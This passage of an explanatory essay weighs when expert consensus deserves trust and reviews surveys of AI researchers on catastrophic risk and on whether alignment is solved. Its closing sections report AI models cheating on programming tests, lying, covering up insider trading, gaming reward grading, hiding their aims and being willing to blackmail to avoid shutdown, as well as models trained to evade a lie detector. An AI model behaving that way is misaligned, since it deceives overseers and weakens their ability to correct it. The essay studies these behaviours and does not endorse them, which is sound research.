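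The condition about lines of evidence replaces an older idea that experts should form their views independently. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add no evidence to the guru's word if they believe it blindly. But scientists routinely rely on one another's results, and large teams achieve more by dividing up the work. Miller concludes that independence mattered only as a stand-in for variety of evidence. If a thousand isolated researchers all used the same flawed method, their isolation would not make their agreement more reliable.

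Aviezer Tucker proposed that uncoerced agreement in a large group is probably knowledge if its members share no bias that could explain it. Miriam Solomon's work suggests a problem with this, because different biases can lead people to the same conclusion. Miller illustrates the problem with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused them. An influential paper had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than from those cured by one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

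Miller argues that varied evidence is not enough either, because people with a stake in the result may have funded all of it. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analysis of smoke. If tobacco companies turned out to have helped fund every study, their money would explain the agreement better than knowledge would. If the consensus included researchers without such funding, it would be much harder to explain by anything other than knowledge.

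These conditions are more useful for finding weak agreements than for confirming strong ones. Checking who funded the studies is fairly easy, but judging whether several lines of evidence really agree requires some understanding of the evidence, which outsiders usually lack. Miller asks only that the evidence appear to agree, and that the experts not ignore or suppress anything that seems to contradict it. Cardiologists in the 1980s would have done badly on that test, because they explained away the earlier drug trials.

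### Vickers's 95% criterion

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a criterion for judging a claim without assessing the direct evidence. He holds that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers argues that no claim meeting this criterion has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity".

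In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers answers three of the philosophers who replied. David Harker worried that scientists may revise even well-established claims. Vickers responds that the criterion applies to carefully worded statements. Researchers may change their minds about how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín asked what certainty offers in practice that being "pretty sure" does not. Vickers agrees that governments often have to act on less than certainty, but points out that scientists distinguish facts from confident opinions. The UN climate panel, for example, leaves the usual confidence label off some statements because it regards them as established.

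All three critics had doubts about diversity. The obvious threat to Vickers's historical claim is nineteenth-century physics, much of which physicists later replaced. Vickers excluded it because its community was a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. Harker asked what would have happened if a diverse community had agreed on the same mistakes. Vickers answered that a more diverse community might have been more cautious, and that in any case it didn't happen.

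Vickers says he is free to set the bar for diversity as high as he likes, because the criterion is only meant to be sufficient. But if people can wait until a claim has failed to decide that the community behind it was too uniform, no failure can count against the criterion. Anyone using it to make a decision should therefore say beforehand what counts as diverse enough. The requirement that scientists call the claim an established fact is easier to check, and it probably does more to keep false claims out.

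A historical record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vickers gives 30 examples of specific facts. If 30 independent claims had met the criteria and none had failed, the failure rate could still be up to about 10%, by the rule of three. With a thousand such claims, that limit would fall to 0.3%. Recent claims count for less because there has been little time to overturn them, and an undetected false claim still looks like a success.

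Mario Alai raises the related objection that if social pressure could produce 95% agreement, past successes would not be a good reason to trust the next case. In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, he therefore asks what could lead nearly everyone to agree for good reasons, and suggests successful predictions that were unlikely to come true by luck. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune within one degree of it. Alai puts the chance of a false theory predicting the position that accurately at about 1 in 180.

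Alai then concludes that the theory had a 179 in 180 chance of being true, without accounting for how plausible it was beforehand. If a theory had a 1% chance of being true beforehand and was certain to predict correctly if true, Bayes' theorem gives it only about a 65% chance after the success. Still, an outsider can understand a prediction like this without understanding the theory, and can see that it might have failed.

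### Dissent

John Stuart Mill argued that dissent corrects people's views when they are wrong and justifies them when they are right. On this view, people who have never heard a serious objection do not know whether their belief could survive one. Solomon goes further and treats lasting dissent as the normal state of a healthy science. Solomon thinks researchers should divide their effort between two rival theories if each explains some results, and that consensus is justified only in the rare case where one theory has all the successes.

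Naomi Oreskes, by contrast, argues in *Why Trust Science?* that a consensus that has come through rigorous peer review is a basis for trust. But both she and Mill trust claims that have survived criticism. An outsider still has to find out whether the critics had a fair chance to object.

Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt risked being sent to a labour camp. Biologists would have appeared to agree with him whether or not the theory was true, so their agreement was not evidence for it. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch the night before faced much milder pressure, but by morning a senior official had been told that everyone agreed to launch.

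A consensus can be trustworthy even when its dissenters are marginalized. Miller acknowledges that mainstream scientists suppress the few who deny that HIV causes AIDS. Suppression alone could produce agreement, so an outsider needs another reason to trust it. In this case, the reason is that patients treated with drugs that attack the virus live much longer. Dissent can also be misleading, since a company with money at stake can pay people to object. An outsider learns more from what the objections were and whether anybody answered them than from whether anyone dissented.

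### Measuring agreement

Using expert agreement as evidence requires knowing how many experts agree. Vickers wants an institute that would regularly survey scientists around the world. Until one exists, he suggests checking whether experts still debate the claim at their main conferences, because they seldom spend time on questions they consider settled.

In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to assess scientific consensus without surveying experts. They treated papers as points in a network and citations as the links between them. Papers on opposite sides of a dispute tend to form separate clusters, and as researchers reach agreement, the divisions between clusters matter less to the network's overall structure. They tested the method on questions that scientists had settled, such as whether smoking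 or coffee causes cancer, and then on disputes about mobile phones and vaccines.

A citation network can show a dispute that an official statement leaves out, but it can't show why a dispute ended. The citation patterns could look similar whether researchers had tested a claim thoroughly or had all adopted the same poor proxy. The network would also omit people who never published their doubts, such as the engineers who wrote internal memos about the shuttle's O-rings.

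### Which cases people remember

Sceptics about science often quote Lord Kelvin, who reportedly said around 1900 that there was nothing new to discover in physics. Doctors tell a similar story about William Stewart, the US Surgeon General in the late 1960s, who supposedly said it was time to close the book on infectious disease. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* (Spellberg and Taylor-Blake, 2013) describes a search for the source, which found no evidence that Stewart ever said this but did find speeches in which he warned against complacency.

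Even when the stories are true, they are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts have agreed on 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. If historians write about all 20 failures and only 20 of the 980 successes, half the famous cases will be failures, although the experts were wrong only 2% of the time. The cases in the preceding sections have this problem. They are well documented largely because something went wrong or people feared it would, so we can't estimate a failure rate by counting them.

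Selection can also hide failures. Without a large randomised trial, cardiologists might have gone on prescribing encainide, and nobody would now list it among the mistakes of medicine. A fair estimate of how often expert agreement is wrong would require a list of agreed claims from before anyone knew which would fail. Among the earlier cases, the reviews of medical reversals come closest to this, but they cover only treatments that researchers had chosen to test.

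### Comparing the cases

Historical cases can still help show which kinds of agreement fail. But anyone who applies these theories to past cases already knows how the cases turned out, so it is easy to find a missing condition in every failure.

None of the main failures clearly met Vickers's criterion. Working engineers rejected NASA's risk figure, experts disagreed widely about reactor failures, and many cardiologists did not prescribe rhythm drugs to patients like those in the trial. Modellers had warned about the conditions for withdrawing the polio vaccine. Computer scientists widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis but called it a hypothesis. These cases support Vickers, or at least don't contradict him. They also suggest that outsiders are more likely to go wrong by mistaking an official position or a common practice for a consensus than by trusting a real one.

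The certification of smallpox eradication fits Miller's conditions well. The commissions used agreed criteria, drew on evidence from searches, scars and laboratories, and included members from countries that would suffer if the commissions were wrong. The researchers who studied the Exponential Time Hypothesis were a large international community with clear standards, but nearly all the evidence for it was of one kind: nobody had found a fast enough algorithm.

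The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition are a harder case for Miller. They were a small group working in secret, and outsiders could not assess their agreement. They were still right, because their worst-case argument was sound. A more diverse group would have given other people more reason to trust the result, but it would not have improved the calculation.

Whether the evidence could have shown failure is a better guide to the value of expert agreement than the number of experts who agree. It is an imperfect guide, because a test that could expose an error may still be unlikely to. For example, the long human search for a fast 3-SAT algorithm could have disproved the belief that none exists, but it was unlikely to find one even if there was one.

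| Claim | Who agreed | Evidence they had | Could it have shown failure? | How the error surfaced, or why none did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle's risk is 1 in 100,000 per flight | NASA's managers, but not its working engineers | 24 flights without a loss | Only a much higher risk; managers explained away the O-ring damage | NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight |
| A major reactor accident happens once in a million reactor-years | Experts polled in 1957, though later estimates varied widely | Mostly judgement | No, there were too few years of operation | A detailed study in 1975 found a much higher rate of core melts, and accidents followed |
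| Suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths | Many cardiologists | Heart recordings, and trials that showed no clear benefit | The recordings could not; trials that counted deaths could | A large randomised trial counted deaths |
| Smallpox is gone | International commissions and WHO | Searches, scar surveys and laboratory tests | Yes, one confirmed case of natural infection would have been enough | No error: the disease was easy to see and the searches were thorough |
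| Withdrawing the type 2 polio vaccine is safe | Campaign planners; modellers attached conditions | Surveillance, immunity estimates and models | Partly, but surveillance missed some outbreaks | Outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children |
| An atomic bomb will not ignite the air | A small group of physicists | Worst-case calculations | Yes, through measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses | No error: nitrogen fused less readily than they had assumed |
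| Particle colliders will not destroy the Earth | Several groups of physicists | Theory, cosmic rays and the ages of stars | Yes, for most of the mechanisms considered | No disaster; critics found gaps in early arguments, and later reviews added stronger ones |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Most researchers in the field, as a conjecture | Decades without a fast enough algorithm | Yes, but the searchers had similar training and methods | AI systems found an algorithm in October 2026 |
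| The full AES cipher is secure | Cryptographers | 25 years of attacks on AES and weakened versions of it | Yes, attackers publish their progress | No known break: the best attacks on weakened versions are still impractical |
| New defences protect image classifiers | Their inventors and conference reviewers | Mostly the inventors' own tests | Rarely, because the attacks were too weak | Outside researchers designed attacks for each defence |

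## What surveys of AI researchers show

The main surveys of AI researchers have covered how fast AI should advance, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and how hard alignment is, but not whether alignment is solved. The answers still show how far the field is from agreement and how much the results depend on which researchers were asked.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, the most capable systems. This majority view on policy doesn't show what the respondents think about alignment. Some may want a slowdown because they worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, while others may think alignment is unsolved but oppose a slowdown because they expect rival countries to carry on.

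Fewer researchers seemed to want a slowdown three years earlier. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any shift is unclear.

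### A median of 5% for catastrophe

Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 answered. The organisers report a 15% response rate in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team's paper came out in 2025.

Respondents were asked to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

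Opinions varied widely around that median, and while 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, 42% gave it less than 5%. Many also thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The answers also depended on the wording. The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three further questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, and 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control future AI would cause it. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second chance can't be higher than the first. Because the questions were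 assigned at random, the difference probably comes from the wording.

Forecasts of progress were more inconsistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the gap of nearly 70 years is puzzling, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it.

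The 5% figure shows that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously and that they disagree about how likely it is, but it is a poor measure of the risk from AI.

The survey question closest to alignment summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Although 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on. Most respondents (61%) also thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices.

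When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of the survey's respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. The latest available figures are therefore from 2023, before researchers had seen any of today's systems.

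### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Only 3% of the answers named existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were more common. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them.

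O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. But the result doesn't contradict the earlier median of 5%. The question let respondents choose only one worry, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud happening today.

The figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears. Adding these to the categories for existential risk and for alignment and control gives at most 12%, and the true share is probably lower because some answers fell into more than one category.

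O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could forecast AI's effects, which they think hides the uncertainty and diversity of opinion in the field. The complaint is fair about headlines that quote only the median, but less fair about the paper, which shows how widely the answers varied.

### Who answers

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply. In the 2023 survey, the 57% of respondents who thought alignment was harder than other problems made up about 9% of everyone contacted. The true share could range from 9%, if all the non-respondents disagreed with them, to 94%, if all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's answers alone can't narrow the range.

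A survey with many non-respondents can rule out a consensus more easily than it can establish one. Peter Vickers's threshold for consensus is 95% agreement. Only about 15% of those contacted answered the 2023 survey, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that 95% of the whole group agreed. But if 9% of everyone contacted thought alignment harder than other problems in AI, and so presumably unsolved, at most 91% could have thought it solved, which is below the threshold whatever the non-respondents believed. The 9% is an estimate, because only a random subset of respondents got the question. The 2024 survey could not have ruled out a consensus this way, because its analysis leaves out more than 95% of those invited.

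Non-response matters most if people's opinions affect whether they take part. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not produce the 5% median:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.
- The organisers offered payment, typically $50, which gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they came to the questions about extinction.
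- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This is the most persuasive reply to the charge of bias, because such people are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a view. But it also weakens the survey as expert evidence, because the median may reflect little expertise.

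### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept.

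That assumption probably did not create the 5% median, because the question about AI advances causing extinction did not include it and had the same median. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

The worry that asking for a percentage inflates estimates of small risks is harder to answer. In one earlier experiment, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny chance would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This reasonably supports the claim that respondents did not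 mean one in a million, but it gives less reason to think that they could tell 5% from 1%.

Respondents can also be asked whether they agree with a statement, rather than how probable an outcome is. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the 2023 survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The two surveys covered different groups, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but either survey alone would give a reader a different impression of the field.

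### Who counts as an expert

Many AI researchers know little about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked in machine learning or had studied it at graduate level, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. A third of the respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem.

For "instrumental convergence", that share was 63%. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The table in Field's paper implies that at least 37% knew a little about the term, although the abstract gives a figure of only 21% for those who had heard of it.

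Field finds two clusters of belief among respondents. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

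These clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps, because Field links beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about alignment research. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to look for the arguments, and the correlation can't show which came first.

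Alignment specialists know the subject better, but many chose it because they were worried. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that 59 people gave in February 2026. All of them had attended an event about existential risk and agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median is high partly because people who think the risk is negligible seldom attend such events.

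One critic objected that the respondents came from a single cluster of organisations. A commenter named others that were missing, such as the groups around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign Pause AI. The organisers agreed that this had affected the results, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic suggested. Both groups are generally more pessimistic, so including them would probably have raised the median.

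The table compares this result with answers to the closest question from 2023 and with a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, whose figures Grace and colleagues report. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Group | Year asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
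| AI authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| General existential-risk experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

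The highest median is more than 60 times the lowest. Differences in wording and date explain some of the gap, but the four groups in the 2022 study answered the same question and still differed by a factor of 12, so someone who picked experts after seeing their answers could support almost any position.

Specialists have the better claim to be experts on whether alignment is solved, because they know which methods people have tried and how those methods failed. They also tend to worry, which makes their pessimism weaker evidence that the problem is unsolved, since many of them would be pessimistic anyway. But if they agreed that it was solved, that would be stronger evidence, because they would be unlikely to agree without good reason and some would be declaring their own jobs less necessary.

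Many AI researchers who don't specialize in alignment could believe it is solved because current systems seem well behaved, or because they heard that somebody had solved it. They are probably more likely than specialists to agree on a false claim, so their agreement would be weaker evidence, though nobody has measured how often either group would agree on one.

The specialists' advantage could disappear if the group's membership changed. If the most worried specialists left the field and companies hired optimists to replace them, the group could reach a consensus without anyone changing their mind. A survey that followed the same people over several years would reveal this.

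### Employers and access to evidence

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many worried that it could let AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

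The sample can't establish a consensus, even with 20 out of 25 participants in agreement. The interviewers found some participants by searching for papers on the intelligence explosion, and ten through personal networks and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helps to collect different arguments but doesn't make the proportions representative.

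The interviews are more useful for showing where researchers disagree. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. This could be because the company researchers had seen more capable systems, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those companies.

The gap in access may widen. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep such systems for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, university researchers would have to judge whether the most capable systems are aligned without being able to test them.

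Company researchers, however, have a financial interest in the answer. A company can sell its products more easily if people believe they are safe. It may also attract investors by suggesting that its systems will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. One interviewee, a startup founder, said that the leading companies need to raise about $20 billion a year and manage investors' expectations.

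In the 2024 survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%), which we would not expect if they were answering out of loyalty to their employers. Industry and university researchers differed little on some other questions, such as whether companies need permission to train AI on people's work.

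Agreement between company and university researchers on whether alignment is solved would be stronger evidence than agreement within either group, because the two groups have different interests and different access to evidence. Surveys should therefore report each group's results separately.

### How well researchers forecast AI

Researchers' past forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2016, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. Respondents in 2022 gave 2060, and those in 2023, only 14 months later, gave 2047. Systems such as ChatGPT had appeared between the last two surveys, and researchers had evidently not expected such rapid progress.

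The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts repeatedly, which makes it easier to track how their views change. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into weeks or days. The average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance. A reader has argued that the institute misreported the experts' answers. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel revisited a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time.

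Some short-range forecasts have already been tested against outcomes. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions for that year. Other forecasts will take much longer to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

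A good record on short-range questions would be a reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust their judgement of alignment. Similarly, reactor experts who estimated pump failures well might still have misjudged core melts. A poor forecast of capabilities also does not disqualify anyone from judging a safety test. Someone who failed to foresee ChatGPT might still notice that a test could not distinguish an aligned model from one that was hiding its aims.

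### Signed statements

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not call for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a slightly higher count of signers soon after publication.

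A signed statement is a weaker measure of opinion than a survey. It doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign. The organisers choose the wording, often to attract as many signatures as possible, and people who disagree can't record how much they disagree. Employers and colleagues can also see who signed, which may discourage some people from signing and pressure others to do so.

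People may also sign the same text for different reasons, which a count of signatures doesn't show. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who went much further, comparing an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and calling for a coordinated slowdown to survive.

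The list of names can still give a minimum for how many researchers are unsure that people will keep control of future systems. The 1,171 signers would make up at least 5% of any group of up to about 23,400 people. If frontier companies employ fewer AI researchers than that, and most of the signers are researchers, then fewer than 95% of those researchers can be sure of continued control. The statement did not address today's systems, so it doesn't establish what the signers think about them.

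### Asking about alignment directly

If a survey only asks whether alignment is solved, researchers could give the same answer while thinking of different problems. One might be thinking of a chatbot that follows instructions and refuses to help criminals, and another of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

A better question would specify the harm, the conditions and the tolerable rate. For example, a survey could ask how likely a particular type of AI agent is to deliberately disable the controls on it during a year of work with access to a company's computers. It could ask the same about systems much more capable than today's. Respondents should also state which test results they have examined, whether they have worked with unreleased systems and who employs them. Readers could then see whether respondents who had examined the evidence agreed with those who had only heard about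 it.

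## AI alignment: the claim that it is nearly solved and the evidence

Some researchers who call alignment nearly solved mean that today's models mostly do what people want. Others mean that developers will be able to stop a superintelligence from taking over. The first claim had fairly good evidence at the start of 2026, but the second is a prediction about systems nobody has built.

### What "solved" would mean

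Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* gives a definition for superintelligence. People will have solved the problem if they have

- avoided a bad form of takeover by AI systems,
- built the dangerous kind of superintelligent AI agents,
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and
- become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from some of these agents.

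Carlsmith does not require the agents to share human values or to be safe with unlimited power. A world that never builds such agents would avoid the problem without solving it. Carlsmith's later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also concerns "full-blown superintelligences".

Alignment is unsolved by this definition because nobody has met the second condition. Anyone who calls it nearly solved is predicting that current methods, or modest extensions of them, will work on much more capable systems.

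The definition doesn't specify how small the chance of takeover must be before anyone builds such agents. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. If the chance of catastrophe is now 10%, a millionfold reduction would bring it to 1 in 10 million. Russell believes this is possible, but he thinks companies won't do it without regulation.

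### How far the optimists go

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Leike had never been more optimistic, but said that aligning superintelligence was unsolved.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that models are already learning to follow their developers' intentions and that current tools "will probably suffice", though he is not fully convinced. He left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His profile for the MATS research programme, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, describes alignment as solved "for models in the current paradigm". The two remaining problems it lists are future models that developers train much more heavily on results and models that keep learning after release.

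In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic with Leike and is the company's leading pessimist, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His estimate and Dalrymple's may differ by less than a factor of two, while even a 5% risk is 500,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million. Dalrymple's estimate is a reason for relief, but it does not support the claim that alignment is nearly solved.

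### Human values from human text

In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. One of the most impressive systems of the time, AlphaGo Zero, had learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. Developers now begin by training a language model on vast amounts of human writing. The model learns the meanings of words such as "helpful" and "harmless" well enough for developers to guide it with written principles.

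Garriga-Alonso cites as support an experiment in which a model, playing a stock trader under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information and covered it up. The rate of this behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to do what its managers wanted. This is plausible, but a model that breaks the law whenever it predicts that its managers would approve is still unsafe.

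Hubinger largely accepts that training on text is not the main danger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that this stage leads to a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worries more about reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for results. Training a model to run a business for years, for example, would reward it for acquiring money and influence and for staying in operation. If the model developed long-term goals of its own, it would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. In late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying, and thought developers had not yet done enough training of this kind to find out whether it was catastrophic.

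Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model can understand human values well and still learn to do this.

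### Learning from failures

Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expect because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", as Transformer quotes him. He doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to build. Developers can also use each aligned model to help supervise the next. If he is right, developers will be able to recover from mistakes, unlike the physicists at Trinity, who had no second chance if their calculation was wrong.

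Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Alignment methods that had worked until then would fail, and developers' experience with weaker models would be a poor guide.

Hubinger's objection does not depend on a sudden jump. He replied to Garriga-Alonso that a misaligned model would not have to take over the world itself. If developers used it to help design its successor, it could align the successor with its own goals and leave the takeover to a later generation. Developers can correct only the failures they notice, and Hubinger expects failures to become harder to notice once models do work too complex for people to check.

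Today's models behave well, but how much that should reassure anyone depends on what pessimists would have predicted. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They would have given current models a 90% chance of behaving this well if alignment is easy, and a 70% chance if it is hard, because the hard parts come later. The good behaviour raises the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to only 56%. Garriga-Alonso would replace the 70% with a much lower number, because the older theories led him to expect far more ruthless behaviour by now. If that number were 30%, the probability that alignment is easy would rise to 75%.

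In the winter of 2025–26, Leike and Hubinger both thought people could still understand what models were doing. This is no longer true in parts of mathematics, where models are now ahead of the people who oversee them. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which human experts had failed to refute for decades. There is no equivalent of computer proof-checking for whether a model would behave well with more power.

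### How automated auditing scores a model

Several models from early 2025 cheated on programming tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike reports that simple remedies worked. Developers added examples of good behaviour and new training exercises aimed at agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as blackmail. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its rate in tests was "essentially 0".

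Garriga-Alonso cites a study by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and then trained the model to avoid setting it off. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working, even though such training could have taught the model to fool it.

Leike considers automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment so far, though "very imperfect". It uses three AI systems:

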